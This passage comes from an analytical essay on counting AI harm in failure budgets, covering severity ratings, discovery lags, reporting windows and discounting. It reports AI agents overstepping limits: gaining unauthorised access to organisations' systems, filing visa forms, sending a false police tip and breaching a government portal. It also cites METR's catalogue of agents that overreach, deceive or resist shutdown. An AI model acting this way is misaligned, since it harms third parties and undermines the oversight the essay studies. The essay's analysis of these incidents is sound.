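Mylius's tool was the basis of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. In the version Mylius describes, the model rates severity from a structured list of the reported harms. He withheld the original reports' commentary from the model because it contributed to misclassifications. This makes the ratings more objective, but it probably also removes any warning about what might happen next.

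Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker's underlying data, with 1,498 incidents and ten categories. Each category has three ratings instead of one: direct harm, indirect harm (secondary or mediated effects), and harm inferred from the information about the incident. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have the maximum of 5.

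Giudici and colleagues also calculate an index of how far the ratings in each category lean towards the top of the scale. The index is at least as high for the inferred ratings as for the direct ones in every category, and the gap is widest for financial harm, at 0.37 compared with 0.31. Incidents therefore tend to look somewhat worse when an assessor goes beyond the recorded damage. This doesn't show that the inferred damage happened, because the tracker draws on the same reports for all three ratings.

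Harm C's direct financial rating would probably be negligible when the company first logged it. The inferred rating could be higher, but only if the report mentioned that many programs share the code and that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates damage that has happened from damage that may yet happen. A "harm event" is harm that definitely occurred. A "harm issue" is harm that did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring, and a near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent.

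Under these definitions, harm C includes from the start both a harm event, the $1,000 loss, and a harm issue, the exploitable flaw. The flaw leads to a second harm event on day 540. A one-point entry leaves out this information. The definitions don't include a severity score, because Hoffmann and Frase leave severity to future work. An earlier CSET scale on the AI Incident Database rated severity, and counted damage that "nearly occurred" along with damage that occurred. Its lowest level, negligible, covers minor expense that is easy to remedy. A flaw that had cost $1,000 and that nobody had yet attacked would easily fit this level.

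METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores incidents without measuring damage. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores them for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tiers concern the bounds of the task, and the highest concern resistance to an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt.

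On this scale, harm C's score depends on whether the agent introduced the flaw deliberately. If it wrote the flaw by mistake, the case would not qualify for the list. If it planted and disguised the flaw, the case could score highly as soon as somebody discovered it, even if nobody had lost money. Later damage doesn't affect METR's scores, so they avoid the bias of early damage scores. But an accidental flaw gets no score however much it eventually costs, and a deliberate one gets the same score whether it costs $1,000 or $2 million. The scale is useful for judging what agents are inclined to do, but a company could not use it to add up harm.

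*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to harm C. The paper presents eight criteria designed to decide which AI incidents need an international response, and tests them on ten incidents. One involved Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, which had left a database exposed. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to access accounts.

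The realised harm was level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the data. The case would not have met the threshold for escalation on severity alone, but a separate criterion for near misses made it an alert. The same criterion might catch harm C if someone had found the flaw, as happened at Moltbook.

Gomez and colleagues also object that the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 mostly wait for confirmed harm. For example, a developer may notice within hours that a model's weights have been stolen but never learn whether the theft led to the death or injury that California's definition requires. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, because the type of event is alarming enough.

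Such triggers seem right for stolen weights but wouldn't easily extend to harm C. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can observe both the event and the resulting harm. Harm C meets the last condition, since the company has the code and the victims experience the attack. But there were 540 days to intervene, and a single flaw has only a small chance of leading to disaster, so an automatic trigger for every such flaw would go off constantly.

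Even after the attack, the budget would need a rule that assigns the new damage to the old entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures, applies such a rule by counting later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident. This prevents double counting, but someone still has to update the original score.

### Rating how hard a failure is to detect

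Engineers in the car and aerospace industries have long treated a failure as more concerning if it is hard to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail, usually before it reaches customers. In the traditional version, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss it. Multiplying the three ratings gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

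With some invented but plausible ratings, the three harms come out like this:

| Harm | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| B: small repeated error | 2 | 10 | 8 | 160 |
| C: flaw in shared code | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |

The hypothetical budget assigns 60 points to the outage, one to the flaw and none to the repeated error, so the outage ranks first in the budget but last under FMEA. The detection rating accounts for most of this difference. Without it, the products would be 20, 20 and 16. The severity rating also contributes, because an FMEA team considers what a flaw could lead to. The team gives harm C an 8, while the budget records only the first $1,000.

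The standard objection is that these ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rating has no clear meaning. The ranking can also depend on arbitrary labels. If the team had used 9 instead of 8 for the effect of harm C, and kept every effect in the same order, the product would be 162 and harm C would rank above harm B, although neither harm had changed. Partly for such reasons, the car industry's joint American and German handbook replaced the risk priority number in 2019 with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action.

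The problem also affects failure budgets built from published severity ratings. Giudici and colleagues point out that the numbers on the MIT scale do not justify treating the steps between them as equal. If a company deducted those numbers from its budget as points, five incidents rated 1 (negligible) would use up as much of the budget as one catastrophe rated 5. Mylius notes that the same level is not equivalent across categories, so a 3 for privacy and a 3 for physical harm cannot be added either.

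The hypothetical budget avoids this difficulty because its points stand for dollars. It could also account for detection in dollars, by estimating how long a failure would go unnoticed, so no one would have to decide whether an error deserves a 7 or an 8 for detection. Harm B costs about $6,667 a day. If the company would normally catch such an error within a week, the expected damage is about $47,000, or 47 points. If it would take 90 days, the expected damage is 600 points.

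Gomez and colleagues considered the delay before detection as a criterion but rejected it because it is a property of the monitoring, not the incident. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to decide what to do about an incident already found. It is less convincing for a budget, because the same fault in the same model uses 47 points at a company with good monitoring and 600 at a company with poor monitoring, where customers suffer the additional harm.

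### The Post Office Horizon system

The first-report scores of recent AI incidents are hard to test, because few of the incidents are old enough for anyone to know their full harm. An older case, involving ordinary software, can be followed for longer. In about September 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in the system sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses or gains that had not happened. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered this before the system went into use.

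This kind of accounting error does almost no immediate damage, because no money is missing and correcting an entry fixes the accounts. Many of the sums were also small. Some of the people now claiming compensation were held responsible for supposed losses of only tens or hundreds of pounds. At $1,000 a point, the hypothetical budget would have assigned no points to a false shortfall of £200, even if a reviewer had believed the money was missing.

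The damage came from how the Post Office used the figures. It held the postmasters who ran its branches liable for the apparent losses. Between 2000 and autumn 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales, using Horizon data as proof of theft, fraud or false accounting. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000.

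The inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. Some went to prison, some went bankrupt and some became seriously ill. The inquiry heard that the experience had driven some to suicide. It counted about 10,000 eligible claimants in the compensation schemes by mid-2025 and expected at least several hundred more.

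Compensation gives a rough minimum for the financial damage. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), claimants had received about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, more than 26 years after the first installations. The Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act. A reviewer who looked only at the false entry in a branch's accounts could not have scored the harm anywhere near this high.

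Horizon is a less tidy example than harm C because people made the damage worse through a long series of decisions. For assigning blame, it is sensible to give the bugs a low score and treat the prosecutions as a separate and much graver wrong. The inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could produce false data, while the Post Office maintained that the data were always accurate. But a failure budget is supposed to show whether a system is safe enough to keep extending, so it has to account for what people do with the system's output, and here they used it as evidence in court.

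Better severity scores alone would not have prevented the scandal either. Postmasters began to complain about false data almost as soon as Horizon was in use, which gave the Post Office grounds to raise its estimate of the harm, but it rejected their complaints for years. Horizon is therefore strong evidence that a trivial error can lead to enormous damage, but weaker evidence that an honest organisation would have found this out too late.

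### When immediate scoring loses little

For a large class of failures, the damage at first report is close to the total. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, explains why in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. He calls a setting low-stakes when no handful of decisions makes much difference, and only the system's average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

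Christiano proposed this setting as a simplified research problem and did not have failure budgets in mind, but it provides a good defence of immediate scoring. If no small group of decisions can do much damage, and developers correct errors soon after they appear, then any damage that comes after a reviewer sets the score must be small. A company could therefore count only the damage it has already seen against its failure budget.

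The formal version shows what this depends on. Let ρ be the most that any one output can matter, let k be the delay before the developers can retrain on its results, measured in decisions, and let T be the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

Because of the square root, the limit on total loss only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs. But the limit is useful only if ρk, the total damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The mathematical guarantee also holds only for a simple class of problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but says a proof is usually not feasible.

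Immediate scoring is therefore safe if each decision can do only limited damage, the developers discover errors promptly, and they can repair the effects. Harm B meets the first and third conditions, since no error costs more than $20 and the company can refund the customer. It fails the second because the company doesn't log errors this small, so nobody notices them or retrains the model. If the company discovered the fault after a week and retrained the model, the damage would stop at about 47 points, within the budget. The logging threshold looks reasonable as long as someone corrects small errors quickly, but it removes the records that would prompt the correction.

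Harm C fails on all three counts. One decision leads to about $2 million of damage. The flaw goes undiscovered for 540 days, during which the service completes about 180 million more tasks. Retraining would change the code the agent writes in future, but it would not remove the flaw from programs that already contain it or recover the money lost in the attack.

Late discovery was the most important of these failures. The company and its customers could have repaired the flaw cheaply by patching the programs, but only before the attacker arrived. If someone had found it in the first few months, the total damage would have been $1,000 plus the cost of the patches, and the one-point score would have been roughly right.

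Christiano writes that even if every decision is low-stakes, the situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that humans cannot understand. He also accepts that the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He therefore settles for a weaker standard, that the system should do as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what anyone could know at the time. The corresponding score for a flaw like the one in harm C, with a one-in-100 chance of an attack, would be the 21 points of expected damage instead of the one point already visible.

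## Reporting windows and failures discovered late

The third premise is that failures that should count against the budget are discovered before the reporting window ends. A careful reviewer could work out that a flaw like harm C deserves 21 points, but the budget would still miss most of those points if nobody recognised the flaw until the 90 days were over. The premise holds almost automatically for Google's error budget, because monitoring software registers a failed request as it happens. But an AI agent's failure can look like a success until somebody reads the record of what the agent did.

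### The share of failures a window catches

Let L be the mean discovery lag, the average time between a failure and the moment someone recognises it, and let W be the length of the reporting window. The simplest assumption is that an undiscovered failure is equally likely to come to light on any day, however old it is. If L is 180 days, people find about one in 180 of the remaining failures each day. The share still undiscovered after t days is then e^(−t/L), where e is about 2.718. A budget that gives every failure W days to come to light therefore catches

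share caught = 1 − e^(−W/L).

With a 28-day window and a mean lag of 180 days, W/L is 0.156 and the budget counts 14% of failures. The other 86% never enter the sum, however severe they are.

| Mean discovery lag | Caught by a 28-day window | Caught by a 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 61% | 95% |
| 180 days | 14% | 39% |
| 365 days | 7% | 22% |

A four-week window misses very few failures if people usually find them within a week. If it takes 180 days on average to find a failure, the window would have to last 414 days to catch 90% of failures, and one failure in 20 would take more than 540 days to find, which is the delay in harm C.

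Even the 14% is generous, because it gives each failure the full 28 days. If the period ends on a fixed date, a failure on the second-to-last day has hardly any time to come to light. Averaged over the whole period, the share caught is

1 − (L/W) × (1 − e^(−W/L)),

which is about 7% for a 28-day period and 21% for a 90-day one. A rolling window does no better. On any given day, its balance includes only about 7% of the failures from the preceding 28 days.

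Real discovery lags are unlikely to follow this curve closely. Suppose people find half of all failures after an average of two days and the other half after an average of 358 days. The mean lag is still 180 days, but a 28-day window now catches about 54% of failures. Nearly all of these come from the first half, and the window catches less than 8% of the second. A company that knows only its mean lag therefore can't tell how many failures its window misses, or which kinds.

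The formula also shows that a window can penalise good monitoring. If a company shortens its mean lag from 180 days to 30, the share of failures discovered within a 28-day window rises from 14% to 61%. Its charges more than quadruple even though its system fails no more often, and a competitor that seldom checks its agents' work would have more of its budget left.

### Why growth keeps the count too low

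One remedy is to charge each failure to the period in which someone discovers it, so that late discoveries still count. This works well if the system's use is steady, because late discoveries from earlier periods then make up for current failures that nobody has found yet. If use is growing, there are too few late discoveries to do this, because they come from a time when the system was used less and had fewer failures.

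The size of the gap follows from two rates. Suppose failures occur at a rate of f per year, that f itself grows at a continuous rate g, and that people discover the outstanding failures at a rate d, which equals 1/L. The number of undiscovered failures, U, rises by f a year and falls by dU. After a long period of growth, U grows at the same rate g as everything else, so

gU = f − dU, which gives U = f/(g + d).

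The number of all failures to date, F, also grows at rate g and rises by f a year, so F = f/g. Dividing U by F gives

undiscovered share = g/(g + d).

If use triples every year and the failure rate per task stays the same, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. With a mean lag of six months, d is 2 per year. The undiscovered share is then 1.10/3.10, or about 35%. A budget that counted failures when they were discovered would record about 65 of every 100 failures, and the gap would last as long as the growth did.

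The undiscovered share would be 26% if use doubled each year and 54% if it grew tenfold. Halving the mean lag to three months would cut the original 35% to about 22%. Better engineering also lowers the share, because g measures growth in failures, not use. If use triples each year but engineers also halve the failure rate per task, failures grow by 50% a year and the undiscovered share is 17%.

Late discovery also distorts comparisons between models. Two models might have the same steady use and the same true failure rate, with failures that take 180 days on average to discover. If one was released 90 days ago and the other two years ago, people will have found about 21% of the newer model's failures and 76% of the older one's. The newer model will seem to fail at little more than a quarter of the older one's rate, just when the company is deciding whether to extend its use.

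### AI agent failures disclosed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several agent failures in 2026, often long after they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing old test records on 23 July and found all three cases the next day. On 27 July it told the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its account.

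In a letter to the company, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, dates one of the three incidents, which involved an unreleased research model, to June. The date of the remaining case is unclear. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It disclosed that incident in September, according to Search Engine Journal.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further batch of less serious cases. In one, a model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

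Anthropic's models had also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department during tests. News reports agree that one dates from May 2026 but give different dates for the other 19. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, citing a State Department official. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, crediting Anthropic and the Washington Post. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) also gives August 2026 but names no source for the date.

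The 2025 date is more directly attributed, but one article is thin evidence for it. Anthropic's public report does not settle the year because, as PJ Media notes, it does not identify the agency. According to a White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the incidents Anthropic reported that week were ones it had found in late September.

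OpenAI's disclosures of 16 September cover failures from almost a year earlier onward. The Indian Express describes cases from October 2025, April 2026 and August 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026) reports that another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June and that the company told the government on 10 September. This partisan commentary is the only source here for those exact days. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered any of these four failures, but it must have found each one before disclosing it, so the time from failure to disclosure is an upper limit on the time from failure to discovery.

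Dates in the table are in 2026 unless marked otherwise. Where only the month is known, the number of days is a range. "Late September" means the 21st to the 30th.

| Failure | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Days to discovery | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth test incident | January | August | September | 182–242 | 213–272 |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three July disclosures | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 | 91–120 |
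| Anthropic: test incident of unclear date | April–July | 24 July | 30 July | at most 114 | at most 120 |
| Anthropic: research model's test incident | June | 24 July | 30 July | 24–53 | 30–59 |
| Anthropic: one visa form | May | late September | 9 October | 113–152 | 131–161 |
| Anthropic: 19 visa forms | August 2025 or August 2026 | late September | 9 October | 386–425 or 21–60 | 404–434 or 39–69 |
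| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 | 83 |
| OpenAI: file upload during a citation test | October 2025 | unclear | 16 September | at most 350 | 320–350 |
| OpenAI: file upload by a group of agents | April | unclear | 16 September | at most 168 | 139–168 |
| OpenAI: prompts a model wrote to itself | August | unclear | 16 September | at most 46 | 16–46 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | unclear | 10 September (to the government) | at most 84 | 84 |

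### What the two windows would have caught

A developer can count a failure against its own budget as soon as it discovers the failure, but a regulator that kept the budget would have to wait for disclosure. In the counts below, each row of the table is one failure, with a full window that starts on the day the failure happened.

| Window | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days, charged on discovery | 0 | 4 | 7 |
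| 90 days, charged on discovery | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 28 days, charged on disclosure | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 90 days, charged on disclosure | 4 | 5 | 2 |

No failure in the table is certain to have fallen within a 28-day window under either rule. A 90-day window would have caught at least four of the eleven. Some results are close to the limit. For example, even if the earliest failure disclosed in July happened on April 30, Anthropic published it 91 days later, one day outside the 90-day window.

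The counts also depend on how a single failure is defined, as they did for harm B. If each visa form is a separate failure, there are 29. The year of 19 of the forms is disputed. Under the disclosure rule, a 90-day window would have missed 24 of the 29 failures if those forms date from August 2025, but caught 23 if they date from August 2026.

Eleven cases from two companies are far too few to estimate a typical discovery lag, and the sample is biased in both directions. It leaves out failures that people found quickly. Freedom Bunker lists three of these from the same months: OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in mid-July, which the company disclosed on 21 July; UK government tests on 25–28 July, which the testers reported on 4 August; and an OpenAI training incident on 20 September, which the company disclosed within a week. If these were included, a 28-day window would have caught at least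 three of the 14 cases.

The opposite bias is harder to correct. The table includes only failures that somebody has found, so a recent failure can appear there only if its lag was short. Suppose the true mean lag is 180 days and a researcher looks at failures that all happened 180 days ago. People will have found 63% of them, with an average lag of 75 days. The remaining 37% have no known lag, so averaging the known cases makes discovery look much faster than it is.

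These discoveries also came at an uneven rate, although the formulas assume a steady one. Anthropic found three incidents in one day because it had started going through its records, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Without that disclosure, the lags might have been much longer. The people affected could not be relied on to report the incidents either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Philadelphia police.

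Some failures don't have a single date from which to measure a lag. On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against bioweapons misuse were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A gap of that length overlaps four or five consecutive 90-day periods. If the company measured the lag from the last day of the gap, it could count the failure against only the final period's budget.

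The dates are evidence of how long agents' failures can stay hidden, but they don't show that the missed failures did much damage. Anthropic described the real-world impact of its October cases as minimal, and a police tip that went into a spam folder would probably use up little of a budget based on dollars. A costly failure might be discovered sooner because somebody would notice the loss, though in harm C the attacker would notice the flaw first.

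### Legal deadlines start when a company knows

A budget's window and a reporting law's deadline usually start at different times. The window usually starts at a fixed date or at the event itself, so it can close before anyone knows that something went wrong. A legal deadline usually starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. California's 15-day deadline, for instance, runs from discovery.

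A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of a failure has the advantage that it cannot expire while the failure is still hidden. If a law with a 15-day deadline of this kind had covered Anthropic's January incident, the 15 days would have started in August. But the company would have had no duty to report the incident during the seven months it was unaware of it.

The police tip shows that a stricter reporting deadline can achieve little when an incident is discovered late. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after it was sent, and the call to the police came nine days later, on day 81. California's law would not cover a false tip that caused no injury, but nine days would have been within its limit. New York's 72-hour limit, if it ran from the same discovery, would have brought the call forward by six days, to day 75. The police department called the two-month delay in "detecting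 and reporting" the incident unacceptable, and most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

After the October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, but PJ Media notes that it did not specify a penalty. Companies can disclose only the incidents they know about, so a developer that reviews its agents' work thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't.

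It can also be unclear when a company becomes aware of a failure. In the letter to Anthropic, Casar says that in late May an OpenAI team saw models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. A reporting window would have started in May if awareness means that any employee has seen the behaviour, but later if it means that someone with authority has recognised a reportable incident. A failure budget that measures discovery lag from recognition has the same weakness, because a company can delay counting a failure by leaving an observation unclassified.

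### A short window and an account that stays open

Engineers have a good reason to want past reporting periods to stay closed. A team uses its failure budget to decide whether it can release a new version this week, and it cannot do this if charges for failures in any earlier year might still be added. In the hypothetical company, the attack on harm C's flaw comes exactly six 90-day periods after the agent wrote the code. Charging the $2 million on discovery would put the seventh period far over its limit. Releases would halt because of something that happened 18 months earlier, perhaps involving a model that the company no longer runs, and the current team might have nothing to fix.

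Anthropic's handling of its January incident gives this objection some support. The company had investigated the incident less deeply than the other three, partly because it discovered the incident later and partly because an early version of an older model with substantially different training was involved.

But the cause of an old failure can still be present. All four of Anthropic's test incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, and the same kind of set-up error contributed to each. If someone had recognised the January incident within a few weeks, the company could have corrected the set-up before April and might have avoided the other three. When judging whether a failure matters for the next release, it is therefore more useful to know whether its cause remains than how old it is.

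A company can meet both needs by keeping two accounts. The operational budget has a short window, perhaps 28 days, and covers outages and other faults that monitoring reveals quickly. It closes on time, and the team can act on the balance. A separate account of harm stays open. Each entry records when the failure happened, when somebody recognised it and how much damage it has done so far, and no entry expires. When the attacker exploits harm C's flaw, the open account's figure for the first period rises from 61 points to 2,061. The flaw counts against the seventh period's operational budget only if the current agent is still writing flaws of this kind.

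This arrangement could easily fail. A team whose releases depend on one account will focus on that account, and nobody may read the open one. The open account therefore needs to affect decisions too, though slower ones. The hypothetical company might use it each year to decide whether agents should write shared code at all, or how large the next operational allowance should be. Managers would also have to accept that a period they had reported as safe could later turn out to have been very harmful.

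To count failures discovered late, a company also has to keep the evidence. Anthropic could discover the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. A company that deleted its logs at the end of every 28-day window would have had nothing left to search. But storing logs for years costs money, and it puts users' privacy at risk if the logs contain their conversations.

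## Discounting old incidents and future harm

If the company keeps harm C's entry open, it can add the attack's 2,000 points on day 540. The time weight, w, in the formula for the charge determines how much those points count. It reflects the fourth premise, that time should reduce the weight of harm.

Two practices called discounting reduce w: recency decay, which applies to past incidents, and social discounting, which applies to future damage. They have different justifications and produce very different numbers.

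### Two weights for the same damage

Under recency decay with a half-life of H days, an incident that is t days old has the weight

w = (1/2)^(t/H).

With a 90-day half-life, 540 days is six half-lives, so w is 1/64. Of the attack's 2,000 points, 31 remain.

Under social discounting at an annual rate r, damage t years from now has the weight

w = 1/(1 + r)^t.

At a social discount rate of 3% a year, a delay of 540 days gives a weight of 0.957 and leaves about 1,914 points. The rate would have to exceed 1,500% a year to match the 90-day half-life.

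The two weights also move in opposite directions over time. The attack's discounted value is 1,914 points on the day the agent writes the flaw, and it rises to the full 2,000 by the day of the attack, day 540. Recency decay lowers an incident's weight every day.

We get 31 points by measuring the incident's age from the day the agent wrote the flaw. If we measured it from the attack instead, all 2,000 points would count on day 540, and 1,000 would remain 90 days later. The starting date hardly matters for an outage, but for latent harm it determines whether the incident loses most of its weight before the damage happens.

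### A simulation in which incidents fade

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses recency decay in a simulated market where six AI companies compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. An incident lowers customer satisfaction with the company by 0.01 if it is minor and by up to 0.20 if it is critical. The simulation multiplies this penalty by 0.7 each month, so it halves in about two months. After 18 months, roughly the delay in harm C, about 0.16% of the penalty is left, and the same rule would reduce 2,000 points to about three.

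This is a model of how customers react, and nobody has adopted it as a policy for charging harm. Its decay rate is a modelling choice, and Dave and colleagues state that the simulation "predicts no real market". The simulation also leaves out harms such as over-reliance on AI, mental health effects and worker displacement, partly because they are hard to attribute to one company, as many cumulative harms are.

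One of the real cases that informed the simulation suggests a slower recovery. In 2018, Boeing's 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and its main rival, the Airbus A320 family. Its share fell to 9% in 2020, after the 737 MAX crisis, and was still only 31% in 2024. Customers' memories may explain only part of this, since Boeing did not resume MAX deliveries until December 2020.

In the simulation, how long an incident counts also depends on what is being calculated. A major or critical incident raises the company's modelled risk of another incident for 15 months, without fading. By contrast, a critical incident's effect on customers has almost disappeared after a year. Dave and colleagues explain that past harm is a sign of higher future risk, and that the 15-month limit gives a company's safety culture time to recover.

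### An incident as evidence and as harm

An incident matters to a failure budget in two ways. It is evidence of how the present system behaves, which helps a company decide whether to release the next version. It is also harm that the company has caused and may need to repair. As an incident ages, it can become weaker evidence about the present system even if the harm has not decreased.

Recency decay can make sense as a rule about evidence. Suppose engineers keep changing a system and have the same small chance each day of removing the cause of an old failure. If they remove half of these causes within 90 days, an incident's weight under a 90-day half-life equals the probability that its cause is still there. A regulator who cannot see inside the company might reasonably use this estimate.

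The company itself can usually do better than a 90-day half-life. If it replaced its agent on day 200 and tests showed that the new agent did not write flaws like harm C, the old incident would be weak evidence about the present system, but the half-life would still give it a weight of 21% that day. If the company was still running the same agent on day 540, the incident would be almost as informative as when it happened, but the half-life would have reduced its weight to 1/64.

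None of this affects the harm. Suppose the company retires the agent on day 200 but the flaw remains in the programs its customers use. The attack on day 540 still costs $2 million. The incident might deserve a weight of zero as evidence about the replacement, but its harm should still count for all 2,000 points. Repair is a good reason to reduce the harm total. If the company repaid $500,000 of the losses, 1,500 points would be outstanding, whether it did so after a month or five years.

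The convictions of British postmasters are a real case of harm that outlasted the conduct behind it. The Post Office's own Horizon prosecutions ended in 2013, but many of the convictions stood until 2024. By then, a failure budget that discounted incidents with a 90-day half-life would have given a 2013 prosecution less than a trillionth of its original weight, even though the people convicted still had criminal records.

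Recency decay also hides the accumulating damage from a steady harm. If the company logged every error in harm B, it would add about 6.7 points a day. With a 90-day half-life, the balance would level off at about 866 points, because each day's new errors would add as many points as the old ones lost. The balance would be almost the same after two years as after twenty, which correctly reflects that the system is behaving no worse than before. But over that time, the total damage would have grown from almost $5 million to almost $49 million.

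Fading charges also weaken the incentive to repair old damage. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw in 100, as in the earlier example, and patching harm C's flaw would cost $5,000. The patch would prevent expected damage of $20,000, so it is worth making at any time before the attack. But if the budget charges only 31 points for an attack on day 540, the expected charge is about 0.3 points, or $312, and a company guided by its budget would leave the flaw unpatched.

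### The Ramsey rule

Social discounting has a more developed theory, much of it from the economics of climate change. Economists often build the discount rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published on optimal saving in 1928:

r = ρ + αg.

- r is the annual rate at which future goods or money lose value compared with the same goods or money today.
- ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they experience it later.
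- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- α measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If α is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption. If α is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

A positive ρ means that pain in 50 years matters less than equal pain today. The product αg reflects only that a dollar matters less in 50 years because people will probably have more of them.

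*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the British government's 3.5% discount rate as an example. The rate assumes a ρ of 1.5%, plus an α of 1 multiplied by growth of 2%.

The US government has mainly based its discount rates on market rates. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) explains that the government's 3% rate reflects how an average saver discounts future consumption, while its 7% rate reflects the return on private capital and suits projects that displace investment. A revision of the government's guidance, Circular A-4, took effect in 2024. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes how the administration withdrew the revision in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, with its rates of 3% and 7%.

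The lowest rate in the table below comes from the *Stern Review* of 2006, a British government study of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the review's preferred rate as 1.4%.

| Annual rate | Source of the rate | 2,000 points after 540 days | 100 points after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | *Stern Review* | 1,959 | 50 |
| 3% | US, savers' rate | 1,914 | 23 |
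| 3.5% | UK government | 1,901 | 18 |
| 7% | US, return on capital | 1,809 | 3 |

For harm C, even the highest discount rate reduces the counted value of the later damage by less than 10%. Over 50 years, a 3% rate gives almost seven times the value that a 7% rate does. Some harms fall between these cases. If a missed growth in the colon led to cancer ten years later, 74% of the harm would be counted at 3% and 51% at 7%.

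The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024), written in support of the revised guidance, applies the rates to a health measure that prevents cancers caused by the human papillomavirus. Benefits worth $4,500 in 40 years count as about $300 today at a 7% rate and about $1,380 at 3%. A system that caused such cancers would likewise use up very little of a failure budget that discounted harm at 7%.

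### Stern and Nordhaus

The *Stern Review* called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It argued that the only good reason to give less weight to future people's welfare is the possibility that humanity will be extinct by then, so it set ρ at 0.1%. With an α of 1 and growth of 1.3%, r is 1.4%.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that these choices do not fit the way people actually save and invest. In his simplified example, capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. The Ramsey rule then requires ρ to be 3% if α is 1. It allows ρ to be zero only if α is 2.5. (Nordhaus calls ρ, rather than r, the social discount rate.)

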